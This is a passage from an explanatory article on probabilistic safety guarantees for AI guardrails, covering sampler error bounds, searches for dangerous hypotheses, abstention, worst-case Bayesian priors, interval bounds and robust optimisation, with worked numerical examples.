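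Whether a tighter error limit is practical depends on the certificate. For a chain with the geometric bound 10 × 0.9^n used earlier, tightening the limit from 0.01 to 10^-9 raises the number of steps only from 66 to 219. If the certificate instead relies on counting failures in independent trials, the same change raises the number of trials from about 300 to about 3 billion.

Risk also accumulates over repeated decisions. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a policy that provably meets its specification under a world model whose probability of being wrong at each step is at most ε. Over n steps, the policy meets the specification in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. If ε is 0.001, this lower bound falls to 37 per cent after 1,000 steps. To keep the total risk below 0.001 over 1,000 decisions, a developer could allow each decision a risk of one in a million.

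### Allowing for what the sampler missed

A developer with a certified error bound can add it to the estimate, as above, but a safe action will then fail the test if the bound is loose.

Without a certificate, the developer can treat the missed probability as an unknown, u. If the sampler is accurate in the region it visited, and harm is certain everywhere else, the probability of harm in the two-mode example is (1 − u) × 0.0001 + u:

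| Posterior probability missed, u | Limit on the probability of harm |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 |
| 0.0009 | 0.001 |
| 0.01 | 0.0101 |

The developer can then claim that the risk is below one in a thousand, provided that the sampler missed less than 0.09 per cent of the posterior probability. A reviewer knows which assumption to challenge. But nothing in the run shows how much the sampler missed, so a reviewer who thinks it could plausibly have missed 1 per cent gets no assurance from the claim.

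A physical safeguard can make the assumption easier to defend. If it keeps the probability of harm below 5 per cent under every hypothesis, the claim still holds when u is as high as 1.8 per cent. The developer could also replace u with a more concrete assumption, for example that the hidden quantity cannot exceed 10, and defend it with evidence about the machine. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that every approach to safety depends on assumptions that may be false, and that a formal world model at least makes them explicit.

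### Searching for harmful hypotheses

A developer can also look for the dangerous theory directly by maximising prior × likelihood × probability of harm, which doesn't require the normalising constant. In the two-mode example, this product is 91 times larger for the mode near 20 than for the one near 0, although an accurate sampler would draw 99 per cent of its samples near 0. Bengio and colleagues suggest using trained samplers at low temperatures for this kind of search.

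Once the search has found both modes, the developer can compare their weights. Prior times likelihood is 99 times higher at the peak near 0, and the peaks are equally wide, so the odds are 99 to 1. These odds are correct even if the search missed other modes, because Z cancels in the ratio. If the widths differed, the developer would have to account for that too.

A search can show that an action is unsafe by finding a dangerous hypothesis, but finding none doesn't show that the action is safe, because an optimiser can miss modes too. Engineers or language models can propose dangerous hypotheses without having to cross the low-probability region between modes, though the result then depends on which hypotheses they come up with.

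### Refusing to act

A guardrail can abstain when uncertainty is large only if it can detect that uncertainty. The standard diagnostics look normal after the failed run, so a guardrail that relies on them wouldn't abstain. One that abstained whenever it had no certificate would block nearly every action that depends on a complex posterior.

Refusing to answer can do harm, as when a medical system withholds a correct warning. Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding an answer is the cautious option and say that cases where it isn't need a separate analysis.

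### Worst cases over priors

Safety assessors often have too little evidence to justify a complete prior. In conservative Bayesian inference, they specify only the probabilities they can defend, then use whichever compatible prior gives the most pessimistic answer. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) solve this problem exactly for software that either succeeds or fails each time it is used.

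Suppose an assessor is 90 per cent sure that a program's failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000 uses, and the program has just completed 10,000 uses without a failure. In the worst case, the probability that it will complete the next 1,000 without a failure is about 90.1 per cent. The prior that produces this worst case puts 90 per cent of its weight on a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 and the rest on about 2 in 10,000. A much higher rate would lower the probability less, because 10,000 successes would be strong evidence against it.

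The worst-case figure is pessimistic. The assessor's statement also allows a prior that puts 90 per cent probability on a failure rate of one in a million and 10 per cent on one in 1,000. Under that prior, the probability of a failure in the next 1,000 uses is about 0.1 per cent, compared with 9.9 per cent in the worst case.

The worst-case prior involves only one failure rate for each range the assessor specified, so a computer can find it without sampling. The result still depends on the assumption that uses are independent and equally likely to fail, and Salako and Muhammad cite results showing that small departures from this assumption can matter a great deal. They also stress that a prior that is conservative for one claim might not be for another. For a large world model, the search for the worst prior could miss an important case.

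### Bounds without sampling

A developer could also replace the sampler with an interval method such as GuBPI. If the method proves that the region near 20 has at most 2 per cent of the posterior probability, the probability of harm is at most 0.018, and a guardrail with a limit of one in a thousand would refuse the action. Approving it would require a proof that the region has at most about 0.1 per cent, which is rarely practical for large models.

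*Robust optimisation* picks the action whose worst outcome across a chosen set of possibilities is least bad, without weighting those possibilities by probability. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest something similar for human behaviour, which is hard to model accurately. The world model would list a range of possible behaviours, and the verifier would check the specification against each. In the two-mode example, the set would contain both 0 and 20. The proposed action has a worst-case harm probability of 0.9, so an agent using robust optimisation would prefer an alternative whose harm probability is 0.0005 at both values.

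The agent would make the same choice if the mode near 20 had a weight of one in a billion, even though the proposed action would then be safer. The developer also has to decide which possibilities belong in the set, and there is no protection against any that are left out. He and colleagues argue that proofs covering every scenario are too conservative and take too much computation for robots and vehicles in complex surroundings. They would rather prove that the overall failure rate is below a limit, which allows rare failures but requires accurate probabilities for the scenarios.
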